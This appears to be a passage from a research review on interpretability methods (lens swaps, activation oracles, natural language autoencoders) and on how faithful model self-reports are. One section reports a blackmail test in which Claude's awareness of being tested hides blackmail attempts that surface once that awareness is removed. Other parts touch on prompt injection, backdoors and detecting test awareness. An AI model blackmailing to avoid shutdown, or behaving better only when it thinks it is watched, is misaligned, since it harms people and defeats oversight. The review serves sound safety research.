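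*V*⁺, the pseudoinverse of *V*, finds the two amounts even when the directions overlap, and σ swaps them. If the activations contain 3.0 units of "Spanish" and 0.5 of "French", they contain 0.5 of "Spanish" and 3.0 of "French" after the swap. Any activity unrelated to those two directions stays the same.

When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant" inside the network for the question about legs, the answer changed from 8 to 6. They tested 50 questions that depend on an unstated intermediate step, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 gave the answer that fitted the replacement 70% of the time, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so 54% of the time.

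The method works much better for some concepts than for others. In a test with simple facts, such as a country's capital or the number that follows another, swaps at normal strength succeeded in 42 of 48 cases for countries and in none for numbers. A swap that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence, unless the same swap changes the output on another task.

The directions in the lens also make up only a small part of how a network represents a concept. Gurnee and colleagues made a second estimate of each concept's representation, using the model's activations just before it answered a request to talk about that concept. Only 6% to 7% of the variation in these estimates lay along the main lens directions. Swapping that small part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remaining part was swapped. A model's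 answers about a concept seem to depend mostly on this small part, so a continuation could draw on much information that the answers don't reflect.

### A Spanish passage and a French answer

The central experiment used eight short passages of prose. The language of each was obvious, but the passage never named it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 each passage with several different tasks, and swapped the name of its language for another at the tokens of the question. These are the results for a passage in Spanish:

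| Task | Normal output | Output after swapping "Spanish" for "French" |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language (with a French sentence inserted) | Yes | Yes |

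Across the eight passages, the model almost always named the swapped-in language and gave derived answers that matched it. The swap hardly changed the model's continuations or its judgments about a switch of language. The name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often in all the tasks, so a researcher who read only the activations would have missed this difference.

This is good evidence that the stated language is grounded in an internal state, since only the state changed and the text stayed the same. But the experiment also shows that a grounded report can be unfaithful. With the swap, the model answered "French" when asked for the passage's language, but continued the passage in Spanish. Without the swap, it answered "Spanish" and continued in Spanish, so it would have passed any test that compared its answer with its continuation. The two matched because both came from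 the same passage, even though the continuation didn't depend on the representation that determined the answer.

Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compare this with visual illusions that change what people say about an object but not necessarily how they reach for it. Dehaene and Naccache are neuroscientists whose theory of consciousness inspired the study. They think models may have a similar gap between acting and describing, but that it isn't well enough documented yet. They also cite an earlier finding that a model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with how the network did it.

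An important limit of the experiment is that the swap covered only the question, or the instruction to continue, and left the activations across the passage intact. Attention lets each new token draw on all the earlier ones, so the model could still use the activations at dozens of Spanish words when it continued the text. The result therefore shows that the continuation didn't need the representation of "Spanish" at the question tokens, but it may have used the same representation elsewhere.

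A stricter test would swap the network's representation of the language throughout the passage and at each new token as the model writes. Even then, the continuation might stay Spanish simply because the passage's words are Spanish, and a network can learn that Spanish words tend to follow one another without representing the language's name.

### Counting only when asked

A second experiment made the swap at every token. Gurnee and colleagues used eleven passages with line breaks at a roughly constant width. To continue such a passage, a model has to break each line in the right place, so it needs some record of the line length. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to continue the text, to state the length of a line in characters, or to give the first letter of that number when spelled out.

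The model did all three tasks correctly on nearly every passage. In one example, the lens showed no numbers while the model continued the text. When asked for the length, the model answered "46", and the lens showed numbers at twenty positions. It showed them at more positions when the model had to give the first letter of the length written as a word (F for "forty-six"), although the model never wrote a number in that task.

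The researchers then replaced every count in the forties with the corresponding count in the sixties. The stated length changed from 46 to 65 and the first letter from F to S, but the line break stayed where it was. The lens showed no numbers during continuation, so the swap had little to change, and the unchanged line break is weaker evidence than it looks. The absence of numbers is more informative, because it means the network must have tracked the width in a form that the lens couldn't read and put it into words only when a task required it.

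The question may therefore create the representation that the model then reports. The stated length was correct and drew on information that the network also used for its line breaks, but no count of 46 appeared in the lens before the question. A label such as "regional news report" might also form only in response to a question.

Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern with properties closer to an inferred situation, including the author's dialect, the register and the tone. Before each passage, they asked the model either to give the next word, which depends on the property, or to name the property. When asked for the next word, the model continued a passage in British spelling with "colour", but the name of the dialect appeared in the lens at few positions or none. The name appeared at several positions when the model was asked to identify the dialect.

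These questions came before the passage, so the label could form while the network processed it. If a question comes afterwards, any new label has to form after the passage ends.

The lens can also show a label for a property the text doesn't have. When the researchers told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was in Python, "python" rose sharply in the lens, but a probe for real Python code, built to ignore the lens directions, barely responded. Conversely, a past-tense sentence strongly activated a probe for tense while "past" stayed far down the lens's list. A researcher who sees "fiction" in the lens would need other evidence to know whether the network is treating the text as fiction or the idea of fiction has merely come up.

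### Continuations that do depend on these concepts

Continuations sometimes do use the concepts that appear in the lens. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens showed "fight" before the model had written any of the second line. Swapping the representation of "fight" for that of "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the representation had influenced the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

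In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active lens directions at each token, across a range of layers, while the model predicted the next token in ordinary documents. They kept the directions for words that the model was already likely to write next. At most positions, the predictions changed much less than they did on questions that require several steps of reasoning. The study's examples of predictions that did change depended on the subject of a clinical paper, the historical setting of a quoted speech, and the nationality of the botanist behind a species' name. Without the lens directions, the model still wrote fluently, but its continuations were more generic.

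These examples are closer to an inferred situation than the language of a passage is. Every word of a Spanish passage is evidence of its language, so a network can continue in Spanish by following local patterns. But a network may have to work out the setting of a speech from clues scattered across a page, then use the result in many different ways. That would favour a shared representation, used both to answer questions and to continue the text. However, the examples are a selection, and the researchers removed many concepts at once. They also didn't test whether a single swap changed both the model's description of the setting and its prediction.

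### How the language reaches the answer

If a label forms only when a task calls for it, the information needed to form it must already be in the network. In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, Mazaheri (2026) traced how that information reaches the answer in Qwen3.6-27B, an open instruction-tuned model with 64 layers. Each prompt contained a table that matched four languages to letters, then a three-sentence passage, then one of five instructions. In one example, the passage is in Japanese, and the table gives K for Japanese and V for Swedish.

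| Instruction | What it requires | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | Using the language without naming it | The next sentence |
| What language is the passage written in? | Naming the language | Japanese |
| What symbol corresponds to the language of the passage? | Working out the language and looking it up | K |
| Does the passage contain a question mark? | Nothing about the language | No |
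| Treat the language as Swedish. Which symbol is it? | Looking up a language named in the instruction | V |

The table and passage are the same for all five instructions, so any difference in the activations at the answer must come from the instruction. When Mazaheri deliberately broke this control by printing the language's name for only some instructions, the main effect grew by 26% because the model could read the name.

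The language was more visible in the lens when the model needed it to find a symbol than when the model was checking for a question mark. The model answered 94% of both kinds of question correctly, so the symbol question wasn't simply easier. But a single probe could identify the language from the activations near the answer with either instruction. It picked the right language out of 20 for 58% of the question-mark questions and 81% of the symbol questions. A probe trained on shuffled labels was right at most 9% of the time, and one that only detected the four names in the table and picked among them at random would have been right 25% of the time.

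So the network held information about the language even when the task didn't require it, and the task changed how much of that information was in a form the model could put into words. To find out how, Mazaheri copied activations from a run on one passage into a run on another. If the copied activations encoded the first passage's language, the model should look up that language in the second prompt's table and give the corresponding letter. Copying activations at any layer up to 33 had no such effect. When Mazaheri copied them at layers between 39 and 45, the model chose the predicted letter 23 to 40 percentage points more often than it chose the other wrong letters on average.

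In these middle layers, attention carries information about the language to the position where the model gives its answer. At layer 39, it carried about 16 times as much of this information for the symbol question as for the punctuation question. This fits the idea that a question causes the network to collect information from its reading and turn it into a form it can report. Mazaheri didn't find the full route, because copying parts of the passage's own activations transferred nothing measurable. Copying at layer 39 also cut the model's accuracy on the original question from about 92% to 55%.

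In Mazaheri's experiments, copying the whole state at layer 39, only the output of its attention mechanism, or only one part of that mechanism shifted the lens reading towards the new language by amounts within 12% of each other. But the effects on the answer differed by a factor of 7.4. Copying the whole state made the model choose the predicted letter in 29 of 80 cases, compared with one case for the attention output and none for the single part. A strong reading in the lens is therefore a poor measure of how much a concept influences the output. If "news" ranks first for the harbour sentence and "novel" tenth, we can't conclude that "news" has more effect on the next line.

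The copying experiments tested short answers, so they don't show whether the model uses the same information when it continues a passage. Most of the detailed results also come from one model and one task, although Mazaheri found a similar range of layers in a second model, Gemma-4-31B.

### When the internal state is right and the output is wrong

A list of words from the lens doesn't show how the concepts relate. Given "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist," a list containing both names and both jobs wouldn't show who does what. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (2024) uses probes to read whole statements from the activations, such as "Greg works as a nurse". The method first detects the names and jobs, then matches them using a part of the activations in which a person and that person's job look similar. The researchers developed the probes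 on simple sentences like these and found that they also worked when the same facts appeared in short stories or in Spanish.

They then tested three situations in which a model's output contradicts its prompt: prompt injection, a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that training has attached to a trigger), and gender bias. In all three, the statements they read from the activations still matched the prompt. They call these statements "faithful", meaning faithful to the text. This report calls them accurate instead, because a description built from the probes can be right about the text and wrong about what drives the output. This would happen if the activations contained "Laura is a physicist" while the model wrote as if Laura were the nurse.

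The study is good evidence that a model can give a false answer without having misread its prompt. A model that calls a novel a news report may still contain accurate information about where the text came from. But the researchers chose the possible people, jobs and other properties in advance, and no such fixed list exists for the properties of an inferred situation.

It also matters which token's activations researchers examine. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used prompts in which objects move between boxes, and found that the activations at the final token of Llama-3.1-70B do not hold the contents of all the boxes. The network can keep information at the tokens where it arose and retrieve it later. A researcher who reads only the last token of a passage might find the genre but miss the author, or find nothing, even if the information is present at earlier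 tokens.

### Removing signs of a test

In one case, researchers removed a model's representation of a prompt's purpose. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a scenario that tests whether a model will resort to blackmail. The model is an assistant at a fictional company with access to email, and the messages reveal that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. As the model read the messages, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens before it had written anything.

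The researchers removed the directions for 28 related words and word fragments, including "scenario", "benchmark" and "simulation", at every token in the middle layers. They ran six versions of the prompt 30 times each, with and without the change.

| | Normal | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Model says in its reasoning that the situation is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs (7%) |

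Here the stated purpose and the behaviour changed together, unlike the stated language and the continuation in the Spanish experiment. The obvious interpretation is that both depended on a representation of the situation as artificial. If so, "this is a test" was a faithful but partial description of what caused the model's behaviour. It was partial because the model still declined to blackmail anyone in more than 90% of the altered runs, often giving ethical reasons.

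The change in behaviour could also come from what the model writes rather than what it infers. Removing the direction for "fake" makes the model less likely to write that word. Because the model reasons in writing before it acts, leaving out a sentence such as "this is clearly a test" may change what it does next. In the o3 experiment described earlier, editing such remarks in a model's reasoning was enough to change how often it acted covertly.

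Researchers could separate these explanations by making the model act without written reasoning, or by holding the reasoning fixed while they alter the activations. Removing an equally large set of unrelated directions would help rule out general damage to the model's judgment. Using more prompts would also help, since 180 runs of six similar scenarios are much less informative than 180 different scenarios.

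A separate test supports the view that these words reflect cues in the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues scored how strongly "fictional" and "simulation" were present inside Opus 4.6 on eleven sets of safety and capability tests, then rewrote the prompts to look more like real use. The average score fell on all eleven sets, and the fall was statistically reliable on eight. Like cue editing, this links the internal signal to the text, but it doesn't show how the signal affects the model's behaviour.

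### From language to author and purpose

The finding most likely to generalize is that a model's answer and its continuation can rely on different representations even when they agree. This could easily apply to authors and genres. A model might continue a passage in a writer's style because of the passage's sentence rhythms, but name that writer because of its subject matter. Both outputs would match the same writer, but changing the subject matter would change only the name, not the style.

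It is an open question whether authors and genres behave more like the language of a passage or the setting of a speech. Gurnee and colleagues found one part of a network that connects British spellings such as "labour" to Commonwealth countries mentioned nearby. They speculate that this part helps the model work out a speaker's nationality, but they didn't test whether it affects what the model says about the author or how it continues the text.

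Most descriptions of a situation also don't fit in one token. Gurnee and colleagues have built a version of the lens for longer words and names. For each one, they average the activations at the end of many passages it would naturally complete, then compare the result with the average for other words. When they asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and used this method to replace "Tchaikovsky" with "Beethoven" inside the network, the answer changed from "Russian" to "German". A similar swap between two novelists' names looks feasible, but it would again require testing the continuation as well as the answer. Another method has a second model describe activations in whole sentences, but that model may itself confabulate.

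A lens with a larger vocabulary would still struggle with the novel that opens with a page of invented newspaper copy. It might list both "news" and "novel", but a list can't show which contains the other. Propositional probes address this kind of problem, but so far only for a small set of facts that the researchers chose.

A further difficulty is that the network may represent only one situation when the prompt fits two. Dehaene and colleagues asked whether a concept enters the network's reportable state all at once, as their theory predicts for people. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by feeding in blends of two countries' names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activations reflected the blend roughly in proportion. From about 38% of the way through the network, they were usually close to those for one country or the other. If genres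 behaved the same way, a prompt with a 70% chance of being news and a 30% chance of being fiction might produce an internal state that looked like news alone. But a blended word is an artificial input, and an ambiguous opening sentence may leave both possibilities active.

The missing experiment would change the inferred genre inside the network. In the earlier example, a model called the harbour sentence a news report but continued it mostly as a novel. 42% of its continuations followed a private individual, compared with 10% under a news label. A researcher would first check that "novel" is present in the lens, then swap it for "news" at every token of the sentence and of the text that follows. If the continuation depends on that concept, the 42% should fall towards 10%. Repeating the swap with the question added would show whether the model's answer changes too. As a control, the researcher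 would swap two concepts of similar strength that are unrelated to genre.

Changing the inferred situation inside the network requires access to its weights, or the cooperation of the company that holds them. Gurnee and colleagues have released code for building the lens and found that as few as ten prompts were enough for it to outperform older methods of the same kind. A tester can therefore try the experiment on an open model with modest resources, but the result might not hold for a closed one.

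## Having another model put the internal state into words

A swap can show how a concept affects a model's output, but the researcher first has to know which concept to swap, and the Jacobian lens mostly suggests single words. Researchers have therefore trained other models to take the target model's activations as input and describe them in ordinary language. The target model doesn't have to answer any questions.

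### Two kinds of reader

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained readers to answer questions about activations. An activation oracle receives a row of placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as whether a review is favourable. At an early layer, the researchers add one of the target's activations, *v*, to the oracle's own activation, *h*, at each placeholder:

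$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}.$$

The fraction keeps the direction of *v* and discards its size, so activations from different layers arrive at a similar strength. The oracle is a copy of the target trained further on about a million examples. Some are questions about the instructions a chat assistant was given, and others are yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, the oracle must produce the words just before or after those the activations came from. The researchers need to know the right answer to every training question.

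Natural language autoencoders don't have this requirement. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the target together. The verbalizer receives one activation *h* and writes a description *z*. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the average squared error, and the researchers report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

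$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2, \qquad \text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}.$$

*R*(*z*) is the reconstructor's output and *h̄* is the average activation. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average every time, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect.

This score doesn't depend on whether the text is readable, and in early trials some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while their scores rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which read each text and guessed what a language model would be thinking at that point. This brings the FVE to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning, with a penalty for departing too far from the earlier style, then raises it to 0.6–0.8. Paraphrasing the finished descriptions or translating them into French lowered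 the score only slightly, so the two copies probably weren't using a private code. But the verbalizer was first trained on an outside model's guesses, which may have biased what it writes.

If a researcher asks an oracle whether the target has inferred that a user is Russian, the question suggests an answer. A verbalizer isn't given a question, so it gets no such hint, but the researcher can't direct it to the author or setting, and its description may not mention them.

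### What the descriptions reveal

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it replied in Russian, and the verbalizer's descriptions had mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. They found the same pattern in four more transcripts, each with a different language. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user's first language wasn't English. The researchers later found training examples that paired an English translation of a prompt with a reply in the original language.

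The descriptions may therefore have been wrong about the user but right about what the model had inferred. However, *Would this change your answer?* revisited this case and three others from the same study and found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from an account of the behaviour alone. In this case, the Russian reply was a large clue. The descriptions would be more useful before the model replies, because the prompt alone gives a reader little reason to think of Russian.

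Verbalizers can also detect a prompt's apparent purpose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions at 50 random tokens of each reply and flagged the reply if any description mentioned a test. The method flagged more than 5% of replies on 10 of 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its own words. The method also flagged two of 50 real coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate of flagged replies or left it unchanged. These rates can be used to compare prompts, but they don't measure how confident the model was. On a blackmail test, the descriptions flagged fewer replies than the model's own words did, apparently because 50 tokens were a small sample of a long reply.

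Researchers can edit a description and use it to change the model's behaviour. In one test, the system prompt rewarded even numbers and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to Opus 4.6's activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than after a random change of the same kind. This is good evidence that the description captured something that affected the model's choice, although the original behaviour was sensitive to small details of the prompt. In a similar test on a rhyming couplet, changing a planned "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description worked about half the time.

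Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, came closest to asking who wrote a text and when. They used 901 blog posts by authors in three age groups, 996 excerpts from books in three historical periods, and 849 English essays by writers with nine native languages. They used 32 wordings to ask Qwen3-8B about age group, period or native language, giving it either the text or descriptions of its own activations at four to eight points in the text. For almost every wording, it answered more accurately from the descriptions than from the text.

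So a model can fail to report information about an author that its activations contain. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better than Qwen3-8B did with the descriptions, so a stronger model could infer the information without seeing the activations. Bazzani and Mossing didn't test whether this information affected how Qwen3-8B would continue the texts.

### Right theme, wrong details

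One of Bazzani and Mossing's texts announces a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The description correctly mentioned a university event promoting Korean culture, but placed it at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found more generally that claims about a text's theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and that most false claims were at least related to the text. A description of the harbour sentence might similarly identify it as regional news but name the wrong town.

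*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. Another model split each description into claims and checked them against the text up to that point.

| Measure, across the four released autoencoders | Range |
|---|---|
| Claims that the text contradicted or didn't support | 76–93% |
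| Share of each description taken up by such claims | 55–75% |
| Accuracy when a model classified the text from the description alone | 79–86% |
| Accuracy when a model picked the true continuation out of ten | 97–99% |

A description can therefore be useful even when most of its claims lack support. The first row also counts some correct guesses about the inferred situation as unsupported, such as a guess that the author is a teenager when the text doesn't state or imply the author's age. These figures measure agreement with the text, so they don't show how often a description misreports what the target inferred.

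The studies disagree about whether training makes confabulation worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of false claims that stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues retrained the method on three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. They trace part of the problem to the score. For activations of length 1, the lowest possible average error given a description is

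$$2 - 2\,\lVert \mu(z) \rVert,$$

where *μ*(*z*) is the average of the activations that fit the description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A description that correctly rules out up and down leaves two opposite directions, whose average is zero. The error stays at 2, as if there were no description, so a true but partial description can earn nothing.

Their alternative rewards descriptions that help a network recover an activation from noisy copies of it. This lowered the share of unsupported claims from 84% to 72% on Qwen2.5-7B, from 78% to 61% on Gemma-3-12B, and from 81% to 73% on Apertus-v1.5-8B, with similar accuracy on the prediction tasks. When Bazzani and Mossing instead penalised false claims directly throughout training, the descriptions became vaguer. The Korean event, for example, became an "academic event or presentation" at a likely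 university. Applying the penalty only in a short final phase made the claims more accurate while adding much less vagueness.

Successful reconstruction doesn't show that a description's details are right. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a released reconstructor to judge which of two descriptions better fitted an activation. The activation's own description fitted better than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. Against a fluent alternative with one claim changed to a false one, it fitted better only 60.2% of the time. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points, this isn't clearly better than the 50% expected by chance. Denamganaï treated the verbalizer's own description as the true one, which is a weak assumption given how many false claims these descriptions contain. But the result fits the training method,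 which never requires a description to rule out a close alternative.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* further argues that a sentence can let the reconstructor identify an activation without containing any information about what that activation does. For example, a perfect reconstruction from "regional news report" wouldn't establish that the model continues the text as news.

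### Does the reader add anything to the text?

A reader model might also recover the harbour sentence from the activations and then guess the genre from that text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) tested this possibility with two methods older than natural language autoencoders. One was a reader model trained to answer questions, a forerunner of activation oracles. The other, Patchscopes, inserts an activation into a model that has not been trained for the task.

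The first control gave the same kind of model the text and the question, but no activations. On six sets of factual questions, such as what a country's currency is, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.64 on average from the text alone. The trained reader also scored 0.64, and Patchscopes scored 0.38. Ministral 8B scored 0.68 from the text alone, higher than both methods. In a second control, another model reconstructed the text from the activations, and an ordinary Llama model answered from that reconstruction, again averaging 0.64.

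Li and colleagues then needed facts that only the target knew, so they trained it on biographies of invented people. When the facts fitted stereotypes about the names, the trained reader gave the right country 72% of the time, compared with 36% for a model that saw only the text. After the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, the scores fell to 3% and 2%. When the facts were invented as well as the people, both models scored zero on all six attributes.

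They also reversed the test by training the reader, but not the target, on the invented facts. A reader that relied only on the target's internal state should have scored zero, because the target had never been trained on those facts. The trained reader gave the invented answers 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute, so it was presenting facts from its own training as if they came from the target.

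Karvonen and colleagues' activation oracles did better on a similar test with shuffled facts. They answered about 14% of questions correctly on open models and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5, compared with about 5% for untrained readers of the open models. The oracles did recover some information that wasn't in the text, though the open models answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about these people when asked directly.

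Facts added by special training may be easier to find than an inference from an ordinary prompt. *Would this change your answer?* tested three kinds of tool on naturally occurring behaviour: oracles, natural language autoencoders, and sparse autoencoders, which break activations into simpler features. An AI agent read a transcript and predicted whether an edit to the prompt would change the target model's behaviour. Its predictions were no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone. The autoencoders' descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but explicitly linked them for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. For example, a description containing "clock time" and "news report" wouldn't show that the clock time made the model write news.

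### Blind spots in trained readers

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that a reader trained on a particular model's activations can be worse at interpreting that model than a reader without that training. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to give hints about a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. They then trained oracles on the activations of these copies and asked the oracles for the word.

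In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a copy with a different secret word named it 71% of the time, and those trained on a copy with the same word only 35%. The failure was specific to the word. When one copy had two secret words, "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on a "leaf" copy gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the oracle trained on a "moon" copy did the reverse.

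A simple classifier could still identify the secret word from the oracle's activations. Removing the effects of the oracle's training from layers 18 to 23 restored more of the word's probability than removing them from other layers. The oracle had apparently learned not to report something that was always present in its training data. The differences were smaller for copies trained to refuse all requests for the word. The study covers one model and five words.

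An instruction-tuned model nearly always infers that a user is talking to an assistant. If the effect is general, an oracle trained on the model's activations might learn to leave out this constant part of the situation, even where it affects the model's output.

### Measuring author inference without describing it

*Quantifying Truesight With SAEs*, a proposal on the writer Gwern's website, does not rely on a description. Its premise is that questions give only a lower limit on what a model has inferred, because the model may not be able to put everything into words and nobody can think of every question.

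The proposal is to run a sparse autoencoder on many texts by one author and keep the features that stay the same when the topic changes. These features form the author's persona. A researcher would then fix the persona of author X inside the model while it predicts a text by author Y. The increase in prediction error would measure how much inferring the right author normally improves the model's predictions.

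Adding a description of Y to the prompt should undo some of the increase in error caused by the wrong persona, and the share it undoes measures how complete the description is. In an invented example, the model's error is 1.00 bits per character normally, 1.05 with the wrong persona, and 1.02 once the prompt gives Y's age and country. Those two facts remove 0.03 of the added 0.05 bits, or 60%. The researcher would also need to force an irrelevant set of features as a control, since forcing any features could make predictions worse. The proposal reports no results.

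### Compared with asking the model

A model that reads activations doesn't need the target's cooperation. Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles could name words that the target had learned to keep secret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that asking the target a follow-up question lets it draw new conclusions from the whole text, whereas a verbalizer sees only one activation. They hope that a verbalizer would be honest even about a deceptive target, because its training rewards recording as much of the activation as possible. However, the blind spots show that the reading model can have reporting habits of its own, and it may be unable to put some of the information in the activations into words.

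Asking a model directly works with any chat product, but having another model describe its internal state requires access to its activations, as swapping activations does. Training can also take a lot of computation. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Anthropic has released trained autoencoders for a few open models, which avoids this step for those models. Once trained, the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing every token of a long transcript is impractical.

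The two methods also need different checks for errors. A tester can compare a model's answer with its continuations and with another model's answer. For a description of activations, a tester can catch many false details by checking them against the text the model read, and claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually makes the activations harder to reconstruct from the description than deleting a false one does, but this test is too noisy to show whether an individual claim is true.

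Sampling an oracle repeatedly can help identify which of its answers are reliable. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried this on models with secret words. Single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When they drew ten answers per case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases were left. Filtering by agreement worked because the oracle's errors varied, so it wouldn't catch an error the oracle made consistently.

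### When agreement is evidence

Suppose a model calls a passage fiction, and a verbalizer's description of the model's activations also mentions fiction. How much the description adds to the model's own answer depends on how likely both were to mention fiction anyway.

In a hypothetical case, each description of the internal state has an 80% chance of mentioning fiction when the model's predictions depend on the passage being fiction. If the passage has a chapter heading and a page of dialogue, that chance might be 75% even when the predictions depend on something else. Each mention would then multiply the odds that the predictions depend on the passage being fiction by only 0.80/0.75, or about 1.07. If most readers would take the passage for news, the 75% might be 5%, and each mention would multiply those odds by 16.

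Two independent mentions would multiply the odds by 256, but these are unlikely to be independent, because the verbalizer began as a copy of the target and may make the same mistakes. If the two models always made the same mistakes, the second mention would leave the factor at 16.

Agreement between the answer and the description is therefore most informative about a claim that neither the text nor the question suggests. A tester can find such claims by giving the same text to a closely related model, as in the other-model control, and asking it what the situation is. The evidence is stronger still if the answer and the description both change when a researcher alters the target's activations but not the text.

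Even then, both could be drawing on a label that the model doesn't use when writing the continuation, like the name of the language in the Spanish experiment. A verbalizer applied after that swap might have output "French", matching the model's answer, while the model went on writing Spanish.
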